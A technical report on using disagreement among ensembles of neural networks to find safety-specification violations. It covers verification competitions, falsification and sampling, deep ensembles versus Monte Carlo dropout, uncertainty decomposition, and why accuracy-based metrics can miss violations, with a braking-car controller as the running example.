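# Ensemble Disagreement as a Signal of Safety Violations in Neural Networks

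## Safety specifications, verification and what testing leaves unknown

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs fit a finite collection of examples. The network also produces an output for every input between or beyond those examples. An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, trained for the same task with different random choices or different data. The members tend to produce nearly the same output where the examples determine the answer, but their outputs can differ more elsewhere. The size of that difference on a given input is the ensemble's disagreement. Engineers who test networks for cars, aircraft and robots use disagreement to find inputs where a system may break its safety rules. To judge how far they can trust this signal, they need to distinguish inputs where a prediction is uncertain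 from inputs where the system breaks a rule, and identifying a violation requires an exact statement of the rule.

### From a rule to a number

A safety specification states precisely what a system must or must not do for a given set of inputs. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) defines each property by a set of inputs and a set in which the network's outputs must lie for every one of those inputs. Its running example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on, never gets the highest and therefore worst score.

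The rest of this report uses a simpler example, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. A network sets the brake ten times a second based on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The specification covers every start between 40 and 60 metres away, at any speed between 10 and 20 metres per second, and requires the car to stop at least 2 metres short of the obstacle. This requirement applies to the whole trajectory. No single brake command is safe or unsafe on its own, because braking gently early and braking hard late may both meet the requirement.

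The margin measures how far a run is from violating the specification, and is negative if the run violates it. For the car, it is the gap at rest minus 2 metres. If the brake gives a constant deceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so from a distance *d* the margin is *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) − 2. From 40 metres at 20 metres per second, a deceleration of 8 m/s² stops the car in 25 metres and leaves a margin of 13. At 5 m/s², the car needs all 40 metres and the margin is −2.

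Specifications with several conditions also reduce to one number. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues take the minimum over conditions joined by "and", and the maximum over conditions joined by "or". They prove that a network breaks a property exactly when some input in the set makes the resulting function negative. If the car must also never brake harder than 8 m/s², its margin is the smaller of the spare distance and the spare deceleration. Somebody has to choose how many metres count as much as 1 m/s². That choice changes which runs look close to failure, but not which runs fail.

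### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a specification and usually a time limit. It returns either a proof that the specification holds for every input in the region it covers, or a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. It often runs out of time and returns neither. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this annual competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer.

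Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proofs are harder to check because the competition does not yet require tools to supply them in a form that another program can check. Some claims of proof are probably wrong. One benchmark consisted of 50 cases, each with a counterexample hidden by its designers. The overall winner, the verifier α,β-CROWN, found all 50, while the runner-up, NeuralSAT, reported 12 of the properties as proved and another tool, CORA, reported 18 as proved.

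Verification is difficult because common networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of earlier values, then passes on a positive result unchanged or turns a negative one into zero. Once the verifier fixes which case applies at every unit, the network becomes a single linear formula, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input violates the specification. But *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which verifies ACAS Xu networks with 300 such units each, shows that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check.

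The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, a formula strings together clauses such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them at once. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns such formulas into networks, and the construction can go as follows:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
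- Each clause becomes a unit that computes ReLU(1 − A − B − C). With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the result is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. For "not C", the unit uses 1 − C in place of C.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when no clause fails.
- The second output adds up how far each input lies from the nearer of 0 and 1, which ReLUs can also compute. It is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1.

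An input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 solves the puzzle. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard in this sense even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

All of this concerns the worst case, but Katz and colleagues found that their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs during a search. The best current tools compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the output over a whole region. They split the region, or consider a ReLU's two cases separately, only where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the specification holds. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues report.

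| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10 images) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100 images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet images) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet images) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

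Verifiers can handle some networks with more than a hundred million parameters, but size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16 but much harder to verify, partly because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and partly because the benchmark's designers removed the easy cases. Difficulty also depends on the region of inputs that the proof must cover. Some of the VGG16 cases change a single pixel, while the transformer cases allow every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. Each proof covers only images close to one picture, not every picture a car's camera might take.

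### When the network's output changes its next input

In the braking car, each command changes the distance and speed that the network reads a tenth of a second later. A verifier for such a closed loop has to track the set of states the car could be in through the network and the equations of motion at every step. Computing that set exactly is usually infeasible, so the verifier uses a somewhat larger set that contains it, and the extra states carry over from each step to the next through the fifty steps of a five-second stop.

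*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this harder problem, with four tools and twelve benchmarks. In one benchmark, similar to the braking-car example, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. For five seconds, the gap between them must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The gap initially exceeds this minimum by about 27 to 48 metres, depending on the starting state. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and CORA took about three seconds to prove the property.

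CORA did less well on other benchmarks. In a 40-second spacecraft-docking benchmark with only four state variables, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosing set "explodes over time" and the tool reached no verdict. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each side of the box of starting states to 40 percent of its original length, leaving less than 3 percent of the original volume. How a controller was trained can matter as much as its size. CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary navigation controller, but about 2 seconds for one with the same architecture that was trained to tolerate uncertainty about its state.

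No system in that competition has more than twelve state variables. A car that brakes on camera images takes in thousands of numbers per frame, and nobody has exact equations for the weather, the road surface and the other drivers. Engineers mostly test such systems in simulation. They run many scenarios, compute the margin of each and look for negative values. Because starting distances and speeds vary continuously, almost all combinations stay untested however many scenarios they run.

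### Searching and sampling

Falsification searches for an input that violates the specification, but does not try to prove that none exists. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use an optimiser that tries one input after another, moving towards lower margins until it finds one below zero or the search ends. For the braking car, the optimiser would soon concentrate on short distances and high speeds. The method needs no access to the network's inner workings and is often much faster than a verifier. Any violation it finds is as conclusive as a verifier's counterexample, at least for the simulated system. If it finds none, there may still be a violation among the inputs it never tried, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues still run a verifier at the end.

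SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, samples the input region and refines the extremes it finds. If none violates the property, it reports that the property holds, with high confidence but no proof. On 1,080 cases with small sentence classifiers, the organisers at first accepted 795 of these reports. They accepted only 413 after a recount that allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. Most of the difference must come from inputs almost exactly on the boundary, where the verdict can depend on the hardware that does the arithmetic. Even so, an engineer would not want to call a specification safe if its margin is practically zero.

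Statistical verification tests randomly drawn inputs to bound how common violations are. If fewer than a fraction *R* of all starts are safe, the chance that *n* independent random starts all turn out safe is below *R*ⁿ. A tester who runs *n* of them and sees no violation can therefore state with confidence 1 − *R*ⁿ that at least a fraction *R* is safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) builds on this formula, which needs no knowledge of the network's structure. For the braking car, 4,603 runs without a violation support the claim, with 99 percent confidence, that at least 99.9 percent of starts are safe. Raising that figure to 99.9999 percent with the same confidence takes about 4.6 million runs.

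The formula does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so the method works for systems that no verifier can handle. However, the remaining fraction may contain violations, and the formula does not show where they are. The fraction also refers to the distribution from which the tester drew samples. If the tester samples speeds evenly but real drivers mostly arrive fast, the 99.9 percent figure does not apply to real drivers.

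Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier's answer doesn't show how much of a region is unsafe. It can label two networks unsafe even though one fails in a tiny spot and the other fails across half the region. Listing all the safe regions exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample, so they too use sampling for that task.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the tester has run the braking car many times on a dry, level road and never on a wet slope. They do not know the margin for a start on the wet slope because they have no data there. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and a few dozen runs on the slope would reduce it. Suppose they then repeat one start a hundred times on the same wet road. The car stops in a slightly different place each time because the grip varies from patch to patch and the distance sensor is noisy. This scatter is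 aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system. More runs will measure the scatter more exactly but will not make it smaller.

The border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the engineers choose to measure. If they fit a sensor that reads the grip of the road ahead, a network can learn to predict part of the scatter. High epistemic uncertainty at a point is a reason to run more tests there. High aleatoric uncertainty calls for a larger safety distance or a better sensor, since further tests at that point are mostly wasted.

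An ensemble might show where more testing is needed. Suppose the tester trains five networks on the same few thousand simulated runs, each from different random starting parameters, to predict the margin from the starting conditions. Each network is a surrogate, a fast learned model that stands in for a slow simulation. The training runs include plenty of data from the dry road, so the networks might predict margins between 4.1 and 4.6 metres for the same start there. On the wet slope, where the training data did not constrain their predictions, they might predict anything from −3 to 6 metres. The wide spread marks the slope as a place to test next, and finding it takes only five quick predictions, whereas a simulation might take minutes. It does not establish that the car fails there, since the true margin could be a comfortable 5 metres. Nor does a narrow spread establish that the car is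 safe, because networks trained on the same runs can all be wrong in the same direction, or can correctly agree on a failing margin such as −2 metres.

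## How ensemble members come to disagree and how disagreement is measured

The five surrogates for the braking car learned from the same simulated runs but gave different predictions on the wet slope because training involves random choices. Each network starts with random parameters. The training procedure takes a small batch of runs and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit those runs. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats these steps with the next batch, usually for many passes through the data. Many parameter settings fit the runs about equally well, and the one a network ends up with depends on its starting parameters and the order of the batches.

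Gillis and Trappenberg's (2026) survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credits Fort and colleagues with showing that networks trained from different random starts settle in separate regions of low loss, with parameter settings that fit the data badly in between. Such networks can agree closely on the training data but make different predictions beyond it. For example, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so far enough beyond the data its output follows a straight line whose slope the data barely constrain. Suppose the training data only include speeds up to 20 metres per second, and beyond that speed one member's predicted margin falls half a metre more than another's for each extra metre per second. At 30 metres per second, the gap between their predictions has changed by 5 metres.

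Engineers can also add differences on purpose. In bagging, each member trains on its own random draw from the data. The draw is as large as the original set of *N* examples but allows repeats, so it misses any given example with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, or about 37 percent when *N* is large. Each member therefore trains on only about 63 percent of the examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) found that bagging made its results worse, and that random starting parameters and shuffled data gave enough variety. Members can also have different architectures, meaning different numbers and kinds of layers. This widens the range of possible continuations, but a member with a badly chosen architecture will also disagree with the others where data are plentiful, because it fits the data poorly.

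Sharing parameters between members makes them disagree less. BatchEnsemble stores one set of parameters and gives each member only a few factors that rescale them, so it needs little more memory than a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent evidence that its members compute nearly the same function. Low disagreement in such an ensemble may therefore come from the shared parameters rather than from training data that determine the answer.

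### Deep ensembles

The recipe that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed is known as a deep ensemble. For a numerical output such as the margin, it works as follows:

1. Give each network two outputs, a predicted mean *μ* and a predicted noise variance *σ*².
2. Start each network from its own random parameters, and train it on the full data set in its own random order. For a run with true margin *y*, the loss is ½ ln *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²).
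3. Optionally, add a copy of each training example with every input moved by 1 percent of its range in the direction that raises the loss. This keeps predictions from changing abruptly near the data.
4. Average the members' predictions, giving each member equal weight.

The recommended default is five members. The loss in step 2 discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution. If a prediction is off by 2 metres, the loss is lowest when *σ*² is 4, because a smaller variance increases the second term and a larger one increases the first. For classification, networks output a probability for each class, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Both losses are proper scoring rules, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities.

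A common shortcut is to train networks that predict only a mean and treat the spread of their predictions as the total uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and got worse uncertainty estimates than with networks that also learned the variance. The shortcut has no term for noise in the data, so its uncertainty shrinks towards zero wherever the members agree, even where the real outcomes vary widely.

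They also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The averaged predictions on the letters became less confident as the ensemble grew. Members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter "I", which resembles a 1.

### Monte Carlo dropout as the cheaper substitute

A deep ensemble of five networks needs five times as much storage as one network, and five times as much computation to train and run. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a way to get varied predictions from a single trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same input through the network *T* times.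 Each pass drops different units and gives a slightly different output. The mean of the *T* outputs is used as the prediction, and their variance as the measure of its uncertainty. The method works without retraining on any network that was trained with dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani show that running a trained network repeatedly with dropout on approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all possible parameter settings, weighted by their probability given the data. The passes all come from one trained network and stay near one region of low loss, so they miss the differences between separately trained networks. The size of the spread also depends on the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that any sensible approximation to Bayesian inference has to depend on the training data, but engineers often set the dropout rate without using the data. In the original version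 for numerical outputs, the noise term is constant, so the method cannot represent some inputs as noisier than others.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on driving scenes in which a network must label every pixel. The table shows the averages over three runs, in percent.

| Measure | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | Deep ensemble, 4 members |
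|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true labels (higher is better) | 71.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 |
| Errors among the 80% most confident pixels (lower is better) | 1.20 | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.51 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Familiar pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones (lower is better) | 57.2 | 49.3 | 51.4 |

The ensemble labelled pixels more accurately and made fewer confident mistakes, and dropout did worse than the plain network on both counts. Dropout raised slightly fewer false alarms than the ensemble. Both methods were less well calibrated than the plain network. When a network is well calibrated, pixels it labels with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. Lafage and colleagues blame the ensemble's poor calibration on the altered images they added to the training data.

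Ensembles have a similar record against Bayesian neural networks, a more elaborate method that learns a mean and a spread for every parameter. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) tested both on predicting the energies of titanium dioxide structures and small organic molecules. Ensembles did better on most measures, but the Bayesian networks matched or beat them on calibration error, and on accuracy for the organic molecules. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but add that their lead narrows once the members are well calibrated, and that much of it comes with several times as much training.

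### Measuring the spread of predicted numbers

Let *μ*₁ to *μ*_M be the margins that *M* members predict for one input, and *μ̄* their average. Two measures of disagreement are common:

- variance = (1/*M*) Σ (*μ*ₘ − *μ̄*)²
- width = largest *μ*ₘ − smallest *μ*ₘ

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in metres, like the margin. Width depends only on the two extreme members and tends to grow with the size of the ensemble. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the expected width is about 2.3 standard deviations for five members and 3.1 for ten, so widths from ensembles of different sizes aren't comparable. But width suits a search with a formal verifier because it involves only differences between outputs.

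When each member also predicts a noise variance, the ensemble's total variance has two parts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the members' predictions as an equal mixture of normal distributions. The variance of such a mixture is the average of *σ*ₘ² + *μ*ₘ², minus *μ̄*². Since the average of *μ*ₘ² minus *μ̄*² is just the variance of the means, this rearranges to

total variance = (1/*M*) Σ *σ*ₘ² + (1/*M*) Σ (*μ*ₘ − *μ̄*)².

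The first sum estimates aleatoric uncertainty as the average noise that the members predict. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty as the members' disagreement about the mean. The table applies the formula to invented predictions for the braking car on the dry road, on the wet slope with no test runs, and on a thoroughly tested gravel road.

| | Dry road | Wet slope | Gravel road |
|---|---|---|---|
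| Predicted margins (m) | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.3, 4.6 | −3, 0, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 |
| Width (m) | 0.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Average predicted noise variance (m²) | 0.10 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Variance of the means (m²) | 0.03 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Total variance (m²) | 0.13 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The wet slope and the gravel road have the same total variance, but more runs are warranted only on the wet slope. On gravel, the members roughly agree that the car stops 4 metres clear of the limit on average, with a scatter of about 3.4 metres from run to run. If these predictions are right and the scatter is normally distributed, more than one run in ten violates the specification, even though disagreement is low.

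The accuracy of the split depends on the members' noise estimates. In the loss above, the correction to a member's mean is inversely proportional to its predicted variance. A member that fits some region badly can therefore raise its variance there and learn little more about the mean. Its poor fit then appears as noise in the road. Gillis and Trappenberg mention modified losses that counteract this. If a surrogate models a simulator that always returns the same margin for the same start, the true noise is zero, so any predicted noise is a sign of poor fit.

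### Measuring disagreement between classifiers

Suppose the tester instead trains networks to classify each start as safe or unsafe. Each member outputs two probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest measure counts votes. If *n_c* of the *M* members rate class *c* as the most likely, then

vote entropy = −Σ (*n_c*/*M*) ln(*n_c*/*M*).

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its classes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and for two classes it ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.693. With five members and two classes, vote entropy has only three possible values: 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.500 for four to one, and 0.673 for three to two. Vote entropy ignores confidence, so two members that assign a class 51 and 49 percent count as completely split, although their predictions are almost the same.

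Mutual information uses the probabilities themselves. Write *p*ₘ for member *m*'s probabilities, *p̄* for their average, and *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p_c* ln *p_c* for the entropy. Then

mutual information = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ).

Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Take two members that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the same start. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each member's prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy stay the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is zero.

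More data is needed at the start where the two members confidently make opposite predictions. They cannot both be right, and a few dozen runs from that start would show which is closer to the truth. At the other start, both members predict an even chance, so they already agree. If they are right, the outcome depends on the patchy grip, and more runs would only confirm their prediction. A tester who looked only at the entropy of the average prediction would rate the two starts as equally worth testing.

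Mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from *p̄*. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p_c* ln(*p_c*/*q_c*). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the members' divergences from *p̄*, which is *M* times the mutual information. Other researchers average the divergence over all pairs of members. That average is 0.879 in the first example, but it has no upper limit. If one member puts the probability of failure near zero and another does not, that pair can dominate the result. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence stays bounded because it compares both members of a pair with their midpoint.

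### How rough a small ensemble's estimate is

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of one to ten networks on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. The classification error fell from 22.2 percent with one network to 19.1 percent with five, and only to 18.7 percent with ten. Results like these are a reason to stop at five, but they concern the quality of the average prediction, and the spread of the members' predictions is much harder to estimate from a few members.

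If the members' outputs are roughly normal, the relative error of a standard deviation computed from *M* of them is about 1/√(2(*M* − 1)). The error is 35 percent for five members, 24 percent for ten and 10 percent for 51. The variance formula above also underestimates the variance on average, by a fifth when *M* is five. Farris and colleagues correct for this by dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M*, which gives a standard deviation of 3.7 metres on the wet slope and 0.19 metres on the dry road. Five members are enough to tell these two apart, since an error of 35 percent in either number hardly affects the comparison. Ranking two similar slopes takes more members. With five members, if two inputs have the same true spread and the estimates are independent, the two standard deviations will differ by at least a factor of two about one time in five.

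Mutual information estimated from a small ensemble is also too low on average. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, correct this bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with members left out. They also note that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With ten classes, the limit is 1.61 nats for five members and 2.30 nats for ten or more.

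### The dispute over mutual information

Many researchers read mutual information as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the members' average entropy as the aleatoric part. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic but reject this reading. One of their objections is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner knows nothing, and mutual information is not. A very large ensemble whose predicted failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the conventional picture of knowing nothing, has a mutual information of 0.193. If half the members predicted 0 and the other half predicted 1, it would be 0.693, even though such an ensemble excludes every value in between.

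Wimmer and colleagues also argue that the amount of uncertainty shouldn't change when the same spread of beliefs moves to a different average, but mutual information does change. Two members that predict failure probabilities of 40 and 60 percent have a mutual information of 0.020. For 0 and 20 percent it is 0.075, nearly four times as much. This behaviour is easier to defend when the aim is to choose tests, because telling 0 from 20 percent takes fewer runs than telling 40 from 60. They point out that mutual information was introduced to the field as a way to choose which examples to label.

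The aleatoric estimate can also be wrong. It is 0.325 in the example of the confident opponents, but the true entropy is 0 if the car always stops safely from that start and 0.693 if the outcome is a coin toss. The estimate averages over the members' predictions, and their disagreement is a reason to doubt those predictions. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise warns that a low aleatoric estimate does not make it certain that noise is absent. An ensemble also may not measure mutual information at all. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the definition of mutual information treats the network's parameters as random, with a distribution that depends on the data. Five trained networks are only a stand-in for that distribution.

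Christensen and colleagues found that mutual information and the aleatoric estimate constrain each other when members are confident. If all five members give probabilities of 0 or 1, mutual information equals the vote entropy, which with two classes can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. A value between 0 and 0.500 requires at least one member to give a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which raises the aleatoric estimate. For example, if four members give a start no chance of failure and the fifth gives it a 10 percent chance, the mutual information is 0.033 and the aleatoric estimate is 0.065, twice as large. Christensen and colleagues show that the impossible combinations of the two values all lie where the aleatoric estimate is below ln 2/*M*, which is 0.139 for five members. They prove the exact boundary of this region for two classes and conjecture it for more.

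This matters most for large networks, which tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. In the largest, mutual information made up only about 20 percent of total uncertainty, although these networks were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes. The aleatoric estimate often detected such images better than mutual information did, even though mutual information is the measure meant to capture unfamiliarity. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share of mutual information. A disagreement threshold set for one size of network or ensemble may therefore fail for another.

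In practice, estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order, so these two can carry little separate information. This doesn't prove that the formula is at fault, because rare images may also be the ambiguous ones. The paper makes a similar point. In its own experiments, the correlation between epistemic estimates and aleatoric uncertainty also depended on training, at 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

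The objections matter more for some uses than for others. An engineer who wants to report that a given share of the uncertainty would disappear with more testing needs the split to be correct, and the evidence doesn't justify that much trust in it. Choosing the next test only requires ranking the inputs, and the choice of formula may matter little for that. In experiments on genetic data, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) ranked the same inputs by mutual information and by the standard deviation of the predicted probability. The two rankings were very similar for ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98.

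## Why uncertainty about accuracy is not uncertainty about safety

Every measure of disagreement estimates how far a prediction may be from the truth, but a tester looking for violations needs to know whether the true margin is below zero. The size of the error doesn't determine this. Suppose a surrogate predicts a margin of 13 metres for one start of the braking car, and the true margin is 8. The error is 5 metres, but the car is safe. For another start, it correctly predicts −2 metres, so the error is zero but the car violates the specification. If it predicts 0.3 metres where the true margin is −0.2, the error is only half a metre, but the surrogate wrongly predicts that the car is safe.

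An ensemble can help with both questions if the tester uses the average prediction as well as the spread. If the true margin is normally distributed around the average *μ̄* with standard deviation *s*, the probability of a violation is Φ(−*μ̄*/*s*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a start with an average of 13 metres and a spread of 3 metres, that probability is less than 1 in 100,000. For a start with an average of 0.2 metres and a spread of 0.5 metres, it is 34 percent. A tester who ranked the two by disagreement alone would test the first one first, even though the second is far more likely to lead to a violation.

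Errors inside the controller also differ in their consequences. At 20 metres per second with full braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, or 27 to leave the required 2-metre gap. If it misjudges a distance of 80 metres by 5, the error may have no effect, because the car has about 50 metres to spare and takes a new measurement a tenth of a second later. But if it brakes at the last possible moment and overestimates the distance by 0.5 metres, it starts braking at 26.5 metres and stops 1.5 metres from the obstacle, which violates the specification. If the controller kept no gap, the same error would cause a collision at almost 3 metres per second.

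### What each mistake costs

Squared error penalises a margin prediction equally whether it is half a metre too high or too low. Near the limit, a prediction that is too high can hide a violation, while one that is too low leads at worst to a needless test or stop. Suppose a missed violation is *k* times as harmful as a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability of a violation. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm is *kp* if no alarm is raised and 1 − *p* if one is. Raising the alarm is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 0.1 percent if *k* is 1,000. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally (*k* = 1), which corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent.

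Some mispredictions are also more dangerous than others. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) criticises accuracy, precision and recall for treating all mispredictions as equally hazardous. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of targeted cases that the alarm catches. Some tests of driving alarms use the F3 score, which gives recall more weight than precision but still weights every missed case equally.

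### Which inputs count

Accuracy is an average over the test data, so common inputs dominate it, but violations may occupy only a tiny part of the input region. If the braking car always decelerates at 5 m/s², its margin is negative only for starts above 19.5 metres per second and less than 42 metres from the obstacle. These make up about 0.25 percent of the starts the specification covers. A classifier that labels every start safe would be 99.75 percent accurate but would miss every violation, and any one of them is enough to break the specification.

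An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They distinguish between images that meet the stated operating conditions, images that resemble the training data, and images that the network handles correctly. A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on a familiar one, and a familiar image can fall outside the operating conditions. Dario and colleagues found that about 36 percent of the 12,212 synthetic images in an existing training set showed the runway from positions or angles outside the permitted approach, and they removed these images before training.

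### One prediction or a whole run

Over a whole run, later commands can correct an early mistake or make it worse. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) measured how often large prediction errors damage a run. They simulated 96 driving scenarios of 20 seconds each, in which a car planned its route using predictions of other vehicles' movements. For each scenario, they computed the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, as well as the regret, which compares the car's action with the best action it could have taken if it had known how the other vehicles would move.

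Only seven of the 20 scenarios with the largest prediction errors (35 percent) were also among the 20 with the highest regret. Two random sets of 20 would share about four. In one high-regret scenario, the car predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate, started a lane change and collided. In a scenario with large prediction errors but low regret, it kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes, which did not affect its driving. Regret also rises when the car is merely slow or inefficient, so it is not the same as a negative margin.

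Nakamura and colleagues then retrained the predictor on either the 20 scenarios with the highest regret or 20 random ones. In high-regret scenarios held out from training, the high-regret set reduced the collision cost from 10.8 to 3.8, while the random set reduced it only to 7.2. The two retrained networks' average prediction errors in those held-out scenarios differed by only about 9 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three held-out scenarios.

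False alarms also add up over a run. If each decision has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm that stops the braking car, the chance of at least one needless stop in 50 decisions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. A false-alarm rate that looks low for single predictions can make the car almost unusable.

### How an alarm can score well and miss every violation

Researchers usually judge uncertainty estimates by how well they match or predict errors. Lafage and colleagues compared ensembles and dropout using a software library with 26 metrics in seven categories. These categories include calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but none is for safety violations.

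Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 starts safe with 99 percent confidence each, and 10 of them are violations. Its accuracy is 99 percent, and its average log-likelihood (the usual training loss for classifiers with its sign reversed) is −0.056, where the best possible value is 0. Its expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, is zero. This perfect calibration score doesn't help the tester find the 10 violations. Gillis and Trappenberg also caution that expected calibration error depends on how the tester chooses the groups, and that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour on data that has shifted.

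The area under the ROC curve does show that this classifier's uncertainty scores can't distinguish errors from correct predictions. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen mispredicted input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correctly predicted one, counting ties as half. Here all the scores are equal, so the area is 0.5, no better than guessing. However, the area measures how well the scores separate errors from correct predictions, and most errors may be harmless.

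Suppose a network mispredicts 100 of 1,000 inputs, and 10 of those mispredictions lead to safety violations. Alarm A flags only the 90 harmless mispredictions, while alarm B flags only the other 10.

| Score | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mispredictions caught | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy at identifying mispredictions | 99% | 91% |
| Area under the ROC curve for mispredictions | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Violations found | 0% | 100% |
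| Flags among the 990 inputs without a violation | 9.1% | 0% |

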